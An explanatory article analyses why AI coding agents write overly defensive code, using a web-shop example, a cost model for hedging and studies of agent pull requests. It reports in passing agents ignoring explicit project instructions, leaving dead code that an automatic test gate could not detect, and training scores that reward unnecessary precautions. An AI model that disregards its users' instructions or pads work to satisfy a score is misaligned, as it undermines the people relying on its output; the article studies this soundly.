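# Partial observability and conservative habits in coding agents

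## What a coding agent sees, and the cautious code it writes

A coding agent is a system that uses a large language model to change software on a user's behalf. The user describes a bug or a new feature in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and reports what it did. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Programmers who review this work often find it more cautious than the job requires. For example, the agent may leave an old function in place after writing its replacement, check for a value that cannot occur, or give functions optional settings that nobody uses.

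One explanation for coding agents' cautious code is that they usually work under partial observability, meaning they must act on an incomplete view of the state their actions affect. A careful engineer in the same position would also hedge, that is, add code or work to guard against a failure not yet ruled out. The main rival explanation is that training rewarded code that works and did not penalize unnecessary precautions. Better search tools should end the hedging if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, agents will keep hedging even when they can see the whole program.

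### The loop and the context window

The model only takes in text and produces text. The harness is the program around it that gives it tools, runs its commands and controls how much of each result the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's agent runs. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists a directory. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical example, in which an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits those files, and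 runs the tests again.

Apart from what it learned in training, then, the model's only information about a project is what the current prompt contains. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, measured in tokens (short chunks of text, often parts of words). The window must hold both the prompt and the model's output, and Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The example session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window* has a 200,000-token window, and the harness's core instructions take up 4,200 of those tokens before the user types anything. At roughly ten tokens per line of code, a window that size holds about 20,000 lines, while large projects have hundreds of thousands.

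A larger context window would not solve this problem. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code warns that performance degrades as the window fills, so reading everything would hurt an agent's work even if everything fit. The agent reads selectively instead, and gets what it reads in pieces. A text search returns the matching lines without the functions around them. File-reading tools may return only part of a long file, and a harness may cut off long command output, at limits that vary by product.

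An agent can also lose detail about its earlier work, and may have only one sentence left about a file it read an hour ago. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which according to Anthropic keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed instructions from early on. Claude Code can also hand a job to a subagent, a second instance with its own context window, and the main agent then gets back only a summary of what the subagent read. Claude Code keeps notes between sessions, but it loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them.

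The same documentation's statement that Claude "sees your whole project" is true of access, because Claude can open any file with one tool call. But each edit depends on the text in the prompt when the model writes it, and that text does not include the whole project.

### Partial observability, formally

Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes the prompt and its accompanying context as a map, and the codebase and its real constraints as the territory. Where the two differ, the model has to act on its best guess.

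A standard model for decisions of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training coding agents to predict the results of their own actions. It uses a POMDP to model an agent working on a repository (a project's complete set of files).

| Element | General meaning | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The true situation, which the agent cannot inspect directly | The full repository and the machine environment it runs in, along with the people and programs that depend on it |
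| Action | What the agent does at one step | One tool call: a search, an edit, a test run |
| Observation | What the agent perceives afterwards | The text that the tool returns |
| Belief | The probability of each possible state, given everything observed so far | What the model infers about code it has not read |
| Reward | The score that the agent tries to maximise | 1 if the finished change passes the tests, 0 if not |

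Ge and colleagues' definition does not include the users in the first row, but they need to be added. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a general test of tool-using agents, also counts the user's underlying intent and the running condition of every service as hidden state. An agent cannot learn from reading files whether another company's program calls a function, or whether the user would mind if it broke.

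Belief is the element that matters most for hedging. In an ideal agent it changes with each observation by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Ω(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the chance that action a turns state s into s′, and Ω is the chance of observation o if the new state is s′. States that fit what the tool returned gain weight, and the others lose it. Suppose an agent searches a repository for a function's name and finds one call. This rules out states with ten ordinary calls, but not states in which a script assembles the name from pieces at run time or code outside the repository uses the function. Ge and colleagues point out that this belief would suffice for optimal decisions but that nobody can compute it for a repository. A real model has a learned substitute of unknown quality.

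### Three habits in one function

Take an invented web shop with this Python function:

```python
def get_total(order: Order) -> int:
    total = 0
    for line in order.lines:
        total += line.price * line.quantity
    return total
```

The user asks the agent to rename the function `order_total` and to include shipping in the sum. Only one place in the program calls it, the checkout page, and the code that creates an `Order` always fills in `lines` and `shipping`. Two changed lines would do the job in this function: the new name, and `total = order.shipping` in place of `total = 0`. The checkout call needs the new name as well. A cautious agent might write this:

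```python
def order_total(order: Order, include_shipping: bool = False) -> int:
    if order is None or order.lines is None:
        return 0
    total = order.shipping if include_shipping else 0
    for line in order.lines:
        total += line.price * line.quantity
    return total

get_total = order_total  # kept for backward compatibility
```

It would then change the checkout page to call `order_total(order, include_shipping=True)`. The program works, and the tests pass.

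The last line is a preserved interface, meaning an old function, name or signature (the list of arguments a function accepts) that still works after a change although nothing needs it. If the shop published this code as a library, the line would be good practice, because other people's programs would call `get_total` and nobody could search them all. The maintainers would normally keep the old name working for a release or two.

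The `if` statement is a guard, a check against a bad value or event. It is redundant here because the event cannot occur. The `return 0` beneath it is a fallback, code that substitutes another value or path when the intended one fails. Guards belong where data enters from outside. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests telling the model to validate only at system boundaries, such as user input and external services, and to trust internal code elsewhere. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) is more defensive, and one of its instructions warns the agent that hidden tests will cover inputs beyond the reported example. But that instruction also tells the agent to keep guards few, non-redundant and at the entry point, and adds that a check which rejects a valid case is a new bug.

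In *Good Software Doesn’t Double Check*, a programmer who blogs as Boris the Brave also objects that guards deep inside a program repeat an assumption without enforcing it. As the code changes, the copies become inconsistent and failures appear in unexpected places. The remedy is to establish an invariant, a property that the rest of the program guarantees, and to check it once.

The setting `include_shipping` is an excess default parameter, which is an optional argument that no caller needs, added with a preset value so that existing calls keep working. The default of `False` is meant to protect calls that expect the old totals, but no such calls exist. The setting would be justified if there were a second caller, such as a sales report that must leave shipping out. Ge and colleagues give an example of a justified default, using a function `parse()` that has three callers. Changing its output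 fixes the one failing test but breaks the callers, while adding a default value passes all 242 tests.

So the same line can be prudent or pointless, and a reader can't tell which from the line alone. Deciding evidence is a fact in the repository or the instruction that settles whether a given hedge is needed. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unnecessary precautions, lists examples: the type system excludes the invalid input, calls run strictly one after another, or the project has fixed the versions of the libraries it uses.

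It is harder to say how often agents are too cautious. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents' changes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built on real bug reports from Python projects. They took the changes that solved the task but were longer than the human fix, and had two language models label the reasons for the extra length. The models labelled 20–30% of these changes overly defensive and about 10% overengineered, which includes adding options and parameters that weren't required. Wordiness (around 60%) and work beyond the request (50–65%) were both more common. These figures probably overstate needless caution, because the labelling prompt assumed that the human fix was minimal and optimal, so a useful check that the human forgot would count as excess.

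Models are not cautious across the board, so general caution does not explain the hedges in their code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI code, found that AI code declares many parameters it never uses, a fault similar to adding excess default parameters. But it also found the opposite fault: 17,010 places where C code from a DeepSeek model called a function without checking the result.

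### Three explanations and what they predict

On the limited-view explanation, each hedge protects against something the agent can't see. An agent that has renamed `get_total` cannot rule out a call in a file it never opened. Keeping the old name takes one line, while a missed call breaks the shop. The blogger subjunct makes a version of this argument about old code in general in *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*. Chesterton's fence is the maxim that one should not remove a fence before learning why it is there. Agents follow the maxim but start with so little memory that they rarely know why anything is there, so they write a legacy fallback for a feature that the user added yesterday and wants to replace. If this explanation is right, an agent should drop the hedge once it sees evidence that the hedge is unnecessary.

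The reward explanation is that cautious code comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Goedecke's best guess, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, is that code with fallbacks succeeds more often in training, so models learn to add them. Boris the Brave adds that nothing penalises length or poor quality. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a 2025 post cited by Luo and colleagues that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that stop a program. All three infer the cause from how models behave.

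Published training methods do fit the premise, though. In ANTE, an attempt earns 1 if it passes the hidden tests, with a small adjustment for format and length and no penalty for needless checks. Under such a score, adding a guard that rescues one attempt in a thousand raises the average score, even though the guard almost never fires, because unused guards barely lower it. If this is the whole cause of the hedging, showing the agent the missing facts should change little, because the hedging never depended on them.

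Imitation is the third candidate, since models learn to program from code that people wrote and also tend to match the file they are editing. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) had three models write 1,000 Python functions each and ran an automatic checker on them. It found many code smells, which are patterns such as dead code that suggest poor design, and attributes them to training data full of the same smells. This is plausible, but finding smells in both the training data and the models' code does not establish that one caused the other. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* provides some evidence against simple copying, since it found that the most common defects in human code were of different kinds from the most common defects in AI code.

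If an agent adds guards by imitating the surrounding code, it should write many in a heavily guarded file and few in a file with few guards, whatever it knows about the callers. A habit copied from training code at large is harder to detect, because it would appear everywhere and persist even after the agent was given the missing facts, just as a rewarded habit would. To tell those two apart, an experimenter would have to change the surrounding style or the training while keeping the facts fixed.

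These explanations can also combine. During training, the agent sees only part of each program, so hedges sometimes save it, and unnecessary ones barely lower its score. It learns their familiar forms, such as the null check and the compatibility alias, from human code. The result may be a disposition, a tendency fixed by training that appears across many situations, including ones where its original reason is absent. Such an agent would respond only partly to evidence, which is roughly what Luo and colleagues observed. Across eight models, agents took the precaution being studied in 48.4% of runs when the deciding fact was missing and in 24.2% when it was available to read. A limited view alone would have brought the second figure close to zero, and reward alone would have left the two about equal.

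## Changing a function whose callers are out of view

A function's definition sits in one file, but the code that calls it can be anywhere in the project. An agent that changes how a function must be called therefore runs into the limits of its view straight away. Suppose the web shop from the earlier example has only ever shipped within Britain, and works out the charge from the parcel's weight in grams:

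```python
def shipping_cost(weight: int) -> int:
    return 300 + weight // 5
```

The shop now wants to sell abroad, so the charge also has to depend on the destination. The agent has read this file and the checkout page, which calls the function, but none of the project's other 400 files. If one of those also calls `shipping_cost` with only a weight, making the country a required argument will break that call.

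The agent could make a plain edit, adding `country` as a required argument and updating the checkout page. It could hedge by writing `country: str = "GB"`, so that a call it hasn't seen still runs and gets the domestic rate. Leaving the old function in place beside a new one would have the same effect. Or it could search the project for `shipping_cost` first, and hedge only if it finds another caller.

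### What each choice costs

Let p be the chance that an unseen caller needs the old form, and L the loss if that caller breaks. Let h be the lasting burden of the hedge. Every later reader has to work out whether anything relies on the default, and the next agent to open the file may infer from the default that something does. Let k be the effort of looking, in tokens and waiting time.

The expected loss from a plain edit is then pL. The loss from a hedge is h whether or not the caller exists. Searching first adds a loss of k every time, plus h in the fraction p of cases where the search finds a caller, so its expected loss is k + ph.

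As an illustration, suppose L = 100, h = 2 and k = 1, measured in minutes of a programmer's time, and p = 0.05. The expected time is 0.05 × 100 = 5 minutes for the plain edit, 2 for the hedge, and 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.1 for looking, so the agent should look.

If it had no way to look, it should hedge, because a hedge is cheaper than a plain edit whenever h < pL. Rearranged, that is

p > h/L

which here means any risk above 2%. Looking is cheaper than hedging whenever k + ph < h, or

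k < h(1 − p)

so at p = 0.05 a search is worth making if it costs less than 1.9. Looking also has to beat the plain edit, which it does when p > k/(L − h), or about 1%. The best choice changes as the risk rises:

| Chance of an unseen caller (p) | Plain edit (pL) | Hedge (h) | Look first (k + ph) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Plain edit |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.01 | Plain edit |
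| 0.05 | 5 | 2 | 1.1 | Look first |
| 0.30 | 30 | 2 | 1.6 | Look first |
| 0.60 | 60 | 2 | 2.2 | Hedge |

With these figures, searching for callers is best when the risk of an unseen caller is between about 1% and 50%. Below that range, the agent may as well make the edit. Above it, a caller is so likely that a search would rarely change the agent's decision.

An agent that cannot search is right to hedge at p = 0.05, even though 19 out of 20 of its hedges will protect nothing. A high count of needless hedges in finished code is therefore weak evidence that an agent weighs risks badly. A needless hedge that a quick search would have prevented is much better evidence, because an agent that leaves one without searching has acted as if searching cost more than 1.9, or as if the hedge cost much less than 2.

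### How much looking is worth

Searching is worth min(pL, h) − ph before subtracting the effort of the search. This is the expected loss from the agent's best choice without searching, minus the expected loss that would remain if it knew the answer. The value peaks at p = h/L, where the plain edit and the hedge have the same expected loss. With the numbers above, the peak is 1.96, so a search that takes more effort than that is never worthwhile.

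Searching for a name takes an agent little work, but reading forty matches in context can take a lot. According to Anthropic's prompting guide, Claude Opus 4.6 explores more before starting work than earlier models did, and may gather extensive context that nobody asked for. The guide recommends replacing blanket instructions to use a tool whenever in doubt with instructions to use it only when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem.

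The formula k + ph also applies only when the agent hedges after finding a caller. In a private project, it can usually update the caller instead. If the update takes half a minute, the expected time for searching and updating is 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.025 minutes, and the code contains no hedge.

A more serious assumption is that the search finds every caller. Suppose it finds an existing caller with probability s, and that the agent makes a plain edit if nothing turns up. The expected cost becomes

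k + psh + p(1 − s)L

With s = 0.9, this is 1 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 1.59, which still beats hedging. The break-even point is about s = 0.82, so if the search misses more than roughly one caller in five, the agent would do better to skip it and hedge. Tools that list a function's callers could help by raising s or lowering k.

The model also understates the loss from the hedge, because it assumes that any caller that still runs also works correctly. Suppose one of the unread files produces price quotes for customers abroad. With `"GB"` as the default, it will keep running but quote them the domestic rate. After a plain edit, the same page would have stopped with an error, and somebody would have fixed it. If m is the loss from a silent mistake of this kind, the loss from the hedge is h + pm. With m = 20, that is 3 instead of 2. This strengthens the case for looking for callers first, since an agent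 that had found the quotes page could have updated it to pass the right country.

L also varies a lot, depending on when the break is discovered. In Python, a call with a missing argument fails only when the program reaches it, which may be weeks after release. In a compiled language such as Swift or Java, the compiler rejects the bad call before the program can run, so the agent can make the plain edit, build the project and use the list of errors to find the calls it broke. If L is only 3 for a break caught at that stage, the threshold h/L rises from 2% to 67%, and a precautionary default is hard to defend.

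### When only the tests count

Now suppose that only passing the tests matters, which is close to the training score in ANTE. The lasting burden of the hedge falls on people who read the code later. The score doesn't include that burden, so h = 0.

The expected loss is still pL for the plain edit, but it is 0 for the hedge and k for looking. Hedging now beats the plain edit whenever p > 0. Looking could beat hedging only if k < 0, which is impossible, though the two tie if k = 0. An agent that learned from this score would have no reason to find out whether the quotes page exists, because adding the default gets full marks either way.

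When p = 0, the whole program is in view and there is plainly no other caller. Neither the plain edit nor the hedge lowers the score, so other influences can decide whether the agent adds the default. The model might imitate code where such defaults are common, or it might carry over what worked when p was above zero. Over many training episodes, an unpenalized hedge can become a habit in this way.

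A test-only score also distorts L. Breaking a caller that no test runs, including any program outside the repository, does not lower the score. An agent therefore cannot learn from the score that compatibility matters more in a published library than in a private codebase. In both, the score does not penalize keeping old calls working, and rewards it only where a test uses one.

*Skill Issue* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, contains a direct example of leftover code passing such a check. A language model produced programming tasks with known answers by undoing old pull requests (proposed sets of changes that maintainers can merge or turn down) in the current code. An automatic gate accepted a task if undoing the change made a test fail. In 26 of 280 tasks from one project, the model had deleted the only call to a private function but left the function in place, with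 the solution still in it. The gate could not detect this, because an uncalled function has no effect on any test. A separate static check, which inspects code without running it, found the leftover functions. *Skill Issue* attributes them to forgetting, so they are not evidence that the model was hedging. They do show how h = 0 comes about in practice, since leaving dead code in carries no penalty if nobody writes a check for it.

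### Callers that no search can reveal

The missing callers discussed so far are in the repository. A text search would find most of them, and the agent misses them because it doesn't search thoroughly enough. Other callers are outside the repository, so searching it can't find them.

The users of a published library are the clearest case, and copied code is another. If the shop's documentation once showed how to call `shipping_cost(1200)`, a supplier may have pasted that line into their own script. Stored data can also hold an old call. Many web applications queue slow jobs by saving each one as a function name with its arguments. If last night's queue still contains `shipping_cost` with a single number, the job will fail this morning, even though all the source code in the repository is correct.

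*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that some agents' pull requests were not merged because the agent could not access information the change required, such as private data or resources in a separate repository.

A clean search of the repository does not change r, the chance that someone outside it depends on the old form. The agent should therefore keep the old form whenever r > h/L, however carefully it has searched. With the numbers above, h/L is 2%.

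In a popular library it nearly always will. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of it, whatever the documentation promises. A little arithmetic shows why. If each user independently has a chance q of relying on some detail, the chance that at least one of n users does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

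Suppose q is one in a thousand. With 20 users the chance is just under 2%, about where the hedge becomes worthwhile. With 1,000 users it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. L also grows with the number of users, because a single change can break many programs on the same day.

The law covers far more than names and arguments. Users come to rely on the order in which a function returns its results, the wording of an error message, or how long a call takes. A library maintainer who keeps the old signature may still break a user's code by making the function slower. But every caller uses the signature, so maintainers who replace one usually mark the old one as deprecated and announce when they will remove it. An agent working on a library is right to do the same, even if it can read every file in the project.

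The private shop's function, by contrast, has only a handful of callers, all in one repository, and whoever changes the function can change them too. An agent that treats the shop's code as cautiously as a library's has misjudged which kind of project it is in. Public code contains many libraries, so imitation alone could produce this mistake, even without a limited view or a training reward.

Asking the user is often the quickest way to tell the two apart, since the user generally knows whether anyone outside relies on the code. A question has its own k, which may be large if the agent is working unattended and the answer takes hours. A line in the project's instruction file saying that nothing outside the repository imports this code would answer the question for every later edit. Anthropic's sample prompt for more independent agents instead tells the model to infer what the user most likely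 wants, go ahead, and use tools to fill in missing details rather than guess. That works for callers in the repository, but there may be no tool for finding callers outside it, in which case the agent still has to guess.

Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt* tells the model not to use backwards-compatibility shims (thin layers that keep an old form working) "when you can just change the code". This condition is sensible because it separates code whose callers the model can update from a library whose callers it can't see. The prompt survives in an anonymous collection and supposedly dates from Claude Opus 4.5. If the attribution is right, the prompt also suggests that Anthropic saw enough of these shims to write a rule against them, though it gives no figures.

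### What agents do in real repositories

If agents kept old interfaces out of habit, they should break fewer interfaces than people do. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, tested something close to this on open-source Python projects. They started with 7,191 pull requests by agents and 1,402 by people, and kept those that added features, fixed bugs, improved performance, restructured code or did routine chores. They call each changed file in a commit a patch. For each patch, their tool rebuilt the code before and after the change and looked for 17 patterns that can break a caller, such as a removed function or an altered parameter.

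Agents made a potentially breaking change in 805 of 23,333 patches, or 3.45%. For people the figure was 2,733 of 36,991, or 7.40%. When two of the authors checked a sample of 94 flagged patches by hand, they confirmed 90 and 88 of them. The overall gap hides a split by type of task, however:

| Task | Agents' patches with a potential break | Human patches with a potential break |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
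| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

A habit of preserving compatibility could explain the rows for features and bug fixes, but so could agents getting smaller jobs. Human pull requests in the study averaged about 36 patches, compared with 5 for agent ones, and larger jobs offer more opportunities to alter an interface.

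The other three rows are harder to reconcile with a habit that applies everywhere. In refactoring, agents broke interfaces more often than people did. Agents may drop the habit when the user asks for a change of structure, they may miss callers in large reorganisations, or people may be more careful in them. The study did not test any cause, and it has no data on which files an agent had read.

A breaking change in this count also doesn't mean that anything went wrong. Ferdous and colleagues flag a changed signature even if nobody uses the function. In the shipping example, they would flag an agent that searched the project, updated every caller and made `country` a required argument, but not the agent that added the needless default. The measure roughly shows how often agents leave interfaces alone, but not how often they should have changed them.

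Reverts look more promising, since a revert means someone decided a change was a mistake. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, examined 33,580 pull requests by five agents and found that 2.66% contained at least one commit undoing earlier work. The rate ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. They sorted 500 of these reverting commits by cause. The largest category was "unintended side effects and overengineering" (22.33%), just ahead of code that did not work (22.13%).

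That category combines two opposite errors in hedging. An agent that edits a function without safeguards may miss a caller and cause side effects on other code, while guarding against callers that don't exist is a form of overengineering. Correcting one error makes the other more likely, so the combined 22.33% cannot show whether agents hedge too much or too little.

A needless default is also unlikely to cause a revert, because it breaks nothing. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. This is mildly good evidence of Claude Code's reliability, but its revert rate would be much the same if half of its commits contained an unneeded alias.

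Data on rejected pull requests have a similar weakness. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), only 24 of 600 rejected agent pull requests, or 4%, were classed as unwanted features, a category that covers excessive or unnecessary changes as well as work that did not fit the project's goals. Reviewers had abandoned 228 of the 600. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no stated reason for 33.1% of the 353 rejections it inspected. These figures would also miss cases where a maintainer dislikes a superfluous parameter but deletes it before merging or lets it through.

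The burden h lasts only as long as the hedge does. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that, among functions and classes that developers later removed, those added by agents lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by people. The difference may partly reflect maintainers removing unneeded wrappers, but it could equally reflect agents redoing their own work within the same pull request. The figures also wouldn't include an old interface that an agent kept, because it isn't an addition.

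### Two incidents up close

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reviewed 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of AI coding tools and models. They confirmed 547 as safety failures, a term they use broadly for unintended harm during ordinary work. One report describes an agent that was supposed to update a deployment script but generated deprecated legacy wrappers around the existing function instead of changing it. This is an unusually clear case of preserving an interface, because the wrappers were already obsolete when the agent wrote them.

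Al Hasan and Biswas classify the incident as one of 25 cases of architectural degradation, a category they link to failures of retrieval, in which an agent works from a stale or incomplete picture of the repository. That link would support the limited-view explanation, but it rests on the annotators' judgment, because the evidence consists of users' own accounts, which rarely include a record of what the agent read or ran. In this case, the user complained that Claude Code kept violating explicit instructions in the project's instruction file. If one of those instructions ruled out the wrappers, the agent had the information it needed and ignored it, which would count against the limited-view explanation. The study's description of the incident is too short to establish whether one did.

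The count of 25 out of 547 also doesn't show how common the habit is, because people report an agent that deleted their database far more readily than one that left an extra function behind. The authors acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent severe failures.

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives a first-hand account of the other case. Doernenburg was adding support for GitLab, a code-hosting service, to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. Its existing GitHub functions for fetching public data took an optional access token, written `String?` in Swift. Doernenburg asked an agent, the Windsurf editor running Claude Sonnet 3.5, to write the equivalent functions for GitLab. The agent made the token required, as a plain `String`.

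The mistake surfaced in the next step, when new code passed an optional token and the compiler rejected it. Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, which changed the call to `token: apiToken ?? ""`. This compiles and more or less works, but it uses an empty string to mean "no token" when the language has a proper way to express that, and every other call needs the same patch. The right fix was to add a question mark to the function's declaration so that it accepts an optional token.

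The empty string is a fallback at the call site, so it is not quite an excess default parameter, but the choice resembles the shipping example because the agent worked around a signature instead of changing it. Concern for unseen callers could not have justified this. A Swift function that accepts an optional token also accepts a non-optional one, so existing calls would still have compiled after the repair, and p in the cost model was zero. The agent had also written the faulty signature itself one step earlier.

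A narrow view of the code might still have contributed. The error message pointed to the file containing the call, and an agent that looked only there would have fixed the problem there. Doernenburg does not record what was in the prompt at that moment, and calls the whole account an anecdote.

In a more telling example from Doernenburg, users and organisations overlap on GitHub in a way that requires special handling. They don't overlap on GitLab, but the agent wrote complicated logic for the overlap anyway. Pointing it to the relevant documentation didn't get it to drop the logic. If the agent was hedging only because it lacked information, it should have removed the code once it had the documentation, unless it misread it.

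## Reading files through a window

An agent's tools return a limited amount of text at a time, so the agent can open the right file and still miss the fact it needs. In the web shop, the code that creates an `Order` always fills in `lines`, so a null check in `order_total` is redundant. Suppose this code is on line 2,340 of a 3,000-line file.

The agent can miss this fact in three ways. It may never read line 2,340. It may read the line early, but the harness may remove it from the prompt before the model writes the edit. Or the line may still be in the prompt, and the model may add the null check anyway. Only this last case counts against the limited-view explanation.

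### A viewer that showed 100 lines

SWE-agent, a harness from Princeton, is a well-documented early example of reading files through a window. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that language models need tools designed for them. A model has to process every line, including those a person could skim past, and irrelevant lines can distract it.

Their file viewer therefore showed at most 100 lines at a time, along with line numbers, the file's path and total length, and the number of lines omitted above and below. The agent could scroll or jump to a line by number. In the shop's file, the first view would show lines 1 to 100 and a count of 2,900 more below. Scrolling to line 2,340 would take more than 20 further calls, so the agent would do better to search the file for `Order` and jump to a match. If a search found more than 50 results, the harness showed none of them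 and suggested a narrower query.

The harness also kept only the last five tool results in full and collapsed each older one to a single line, so code the agent had read disappeared from the prompt after five more results.

To test these choices, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks, with a budget of $4 per task:

| Setting | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
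| 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| 100 lines at a time (standard) | 18.0% |
| Whole file | 12.7% |
| 100 lines at a time, full history kept | 15.0% |

With the standard 100-line window, the agent solved 54 tasks, 11 more than with the 30-line window and 16 more than with whole files. The standard error of each rate is about two percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain, particularly between the two window sizes.

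Both drops have plausible explanations. Many functions don't fit in 30 lines, so the agent has to piece them together from several views, with a separate call for each, and may miss a condition just outside the window. Whole files, on the other hand, can be too long. One file that Yang and colleagues use as an illustration has 3,093 lines. At ten tokens a line, it would fill about a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token context window, mostly with code unrelated to the bug.

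The experiment did not isolate these causes, but a test of search tools is consistent with the second. When a tool showed matches one at a time, agents tended to step through all of them, which could use up the budget or the context window. They solved 12.0% of tasks with this tool, compared with 15.7% with no special search tools.

In the last row of the table, collapsing old results raised the success rate from 15.0% to 18.0%, presumably by removing clutter. But it can also hide the one line that would have shown the agent that a null check was unnecessary.

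### Read limits in 2026

Current harnesses return much more per read. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's reading tool returns a whole file if it fits within a token limit. If it doesn't, the tool returns the first page with a "PARTIAL view" notice showing how much of the file was returned and how to request the rest. If a request specifies a range that is too long, the tool returns an error.

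An unofficial guide, *Claude Tooling Context Management Best Practices*, puts the default limits at 2,000 lines and 25,000 tokens. These figures may be out of date, because the guide calls the token limit hardcoded, while Anthropic documents a setting that changes it. Two smaller harnesses, Everruns and Alloy, return 2,000 lines by default. Vercel's *Tool Output Design*, a course on building harnesses, recommends a cap of 500 lines.

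OpenAI's Codex limits the length of every tool result, including file reads. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* sets the limit at 12,000 tokens, or roughly 1,200 lines of code, though this example value may not be the default. According to *Codex CLI Output Control* (2026), Codex truncates or summarises longer results before storing them.

A limit of 2,000 lines covers most source files in full, so when an agent misses something today, it is probably in a file the agent never opened rather than further down one it did open. The shop's 3,000-line file is an exception, because a first read would stop 340 lines before the code that matters. Without a notice that a third of the file is missing, the agent could take line 2,000 for the end and conclude that nothing in the file guarantees `lines`.

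Search results can mislead in similar ways. Claude Code's text search returns only file names by default, so the agent learns which files mention a function but not how they call it. The search also skips files listed in the project's .gitignore. Before version 2.1.208, the tool returned "No files found" when it rejected a search pattern, even if the text existed, so an agent could have concluded that a function had no callers.

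Some harnesses require an agent to read a file before changing it, but this is weak protection. Claude Code applies the rule strictly only to older models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and a text search within the file can satisfy it. The rule also covers only the file the agent is editing, while the evidence about a hedge is often in another file.

### How much relevant code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) measures what agents read during real tasks. It contains 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. For each task, experienced developers started from the known fix and marked the code it depended on, an average of about 460 lines in four files. To check that the marked code was sufficient, the researchers gave GPT-5 only this code from the repository and tested whether any of several attempts solved the task.

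They then ran four models on a 500-task subset, using a simple harness that offered only ordinary shell commands. Each agent had to list the code behind its change before submitting it:

| Model | Relevant lines that the agent listed | Listed lines that were relevant | Relevant code seen but not listed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
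| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |

Even the best model's lists left out about two-fifths of the relevant lines. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The fourth column shows that the agents had also seen code they didn't list. *ContextBench* treats this as code the agents found but didn't use in the final change, which is too strong, because an agent can rely on a function and then forget to list it. The lists record what agents later called important, which is only a rough guide to what they used.

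In one of the benchmark's case studies, an agent called Prometheus was fixing how the Python library Requests handles headers. It read two methods of a dictionary class but not the constructor. As a result, its fix passed the constructor a kind of value that the constructor couldn't handle, and 26 tests failed.

*VulContextBench* (2026) gives a broader estimate of the effect of missing context, using 111 code changes that each introduced a security flaw. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when it saw only the change, and in 75.1% when it also had the relevant code from elsewhere in the repository. Missing context explains many of the failures, but about a quarter of the attempts failed even with that code in the prompt.

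### Safeguards elsewhere in the repository

Whether a guard is needed often depends on checks in other files. For example, if similar functions all make the same check, a new one probably should too. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied how often agents find such checks.

The study's 145 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. In each task, the code that the historical security fix had changed was removed, and a model was asked to write it again. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning any attack. Experts had already marked the safeguards, meaning code elsewhere in the repository that enforces the necessary check or defines the rule behind it. In 74 tasks, they also marked similar code that lacks the check as insecure examples.

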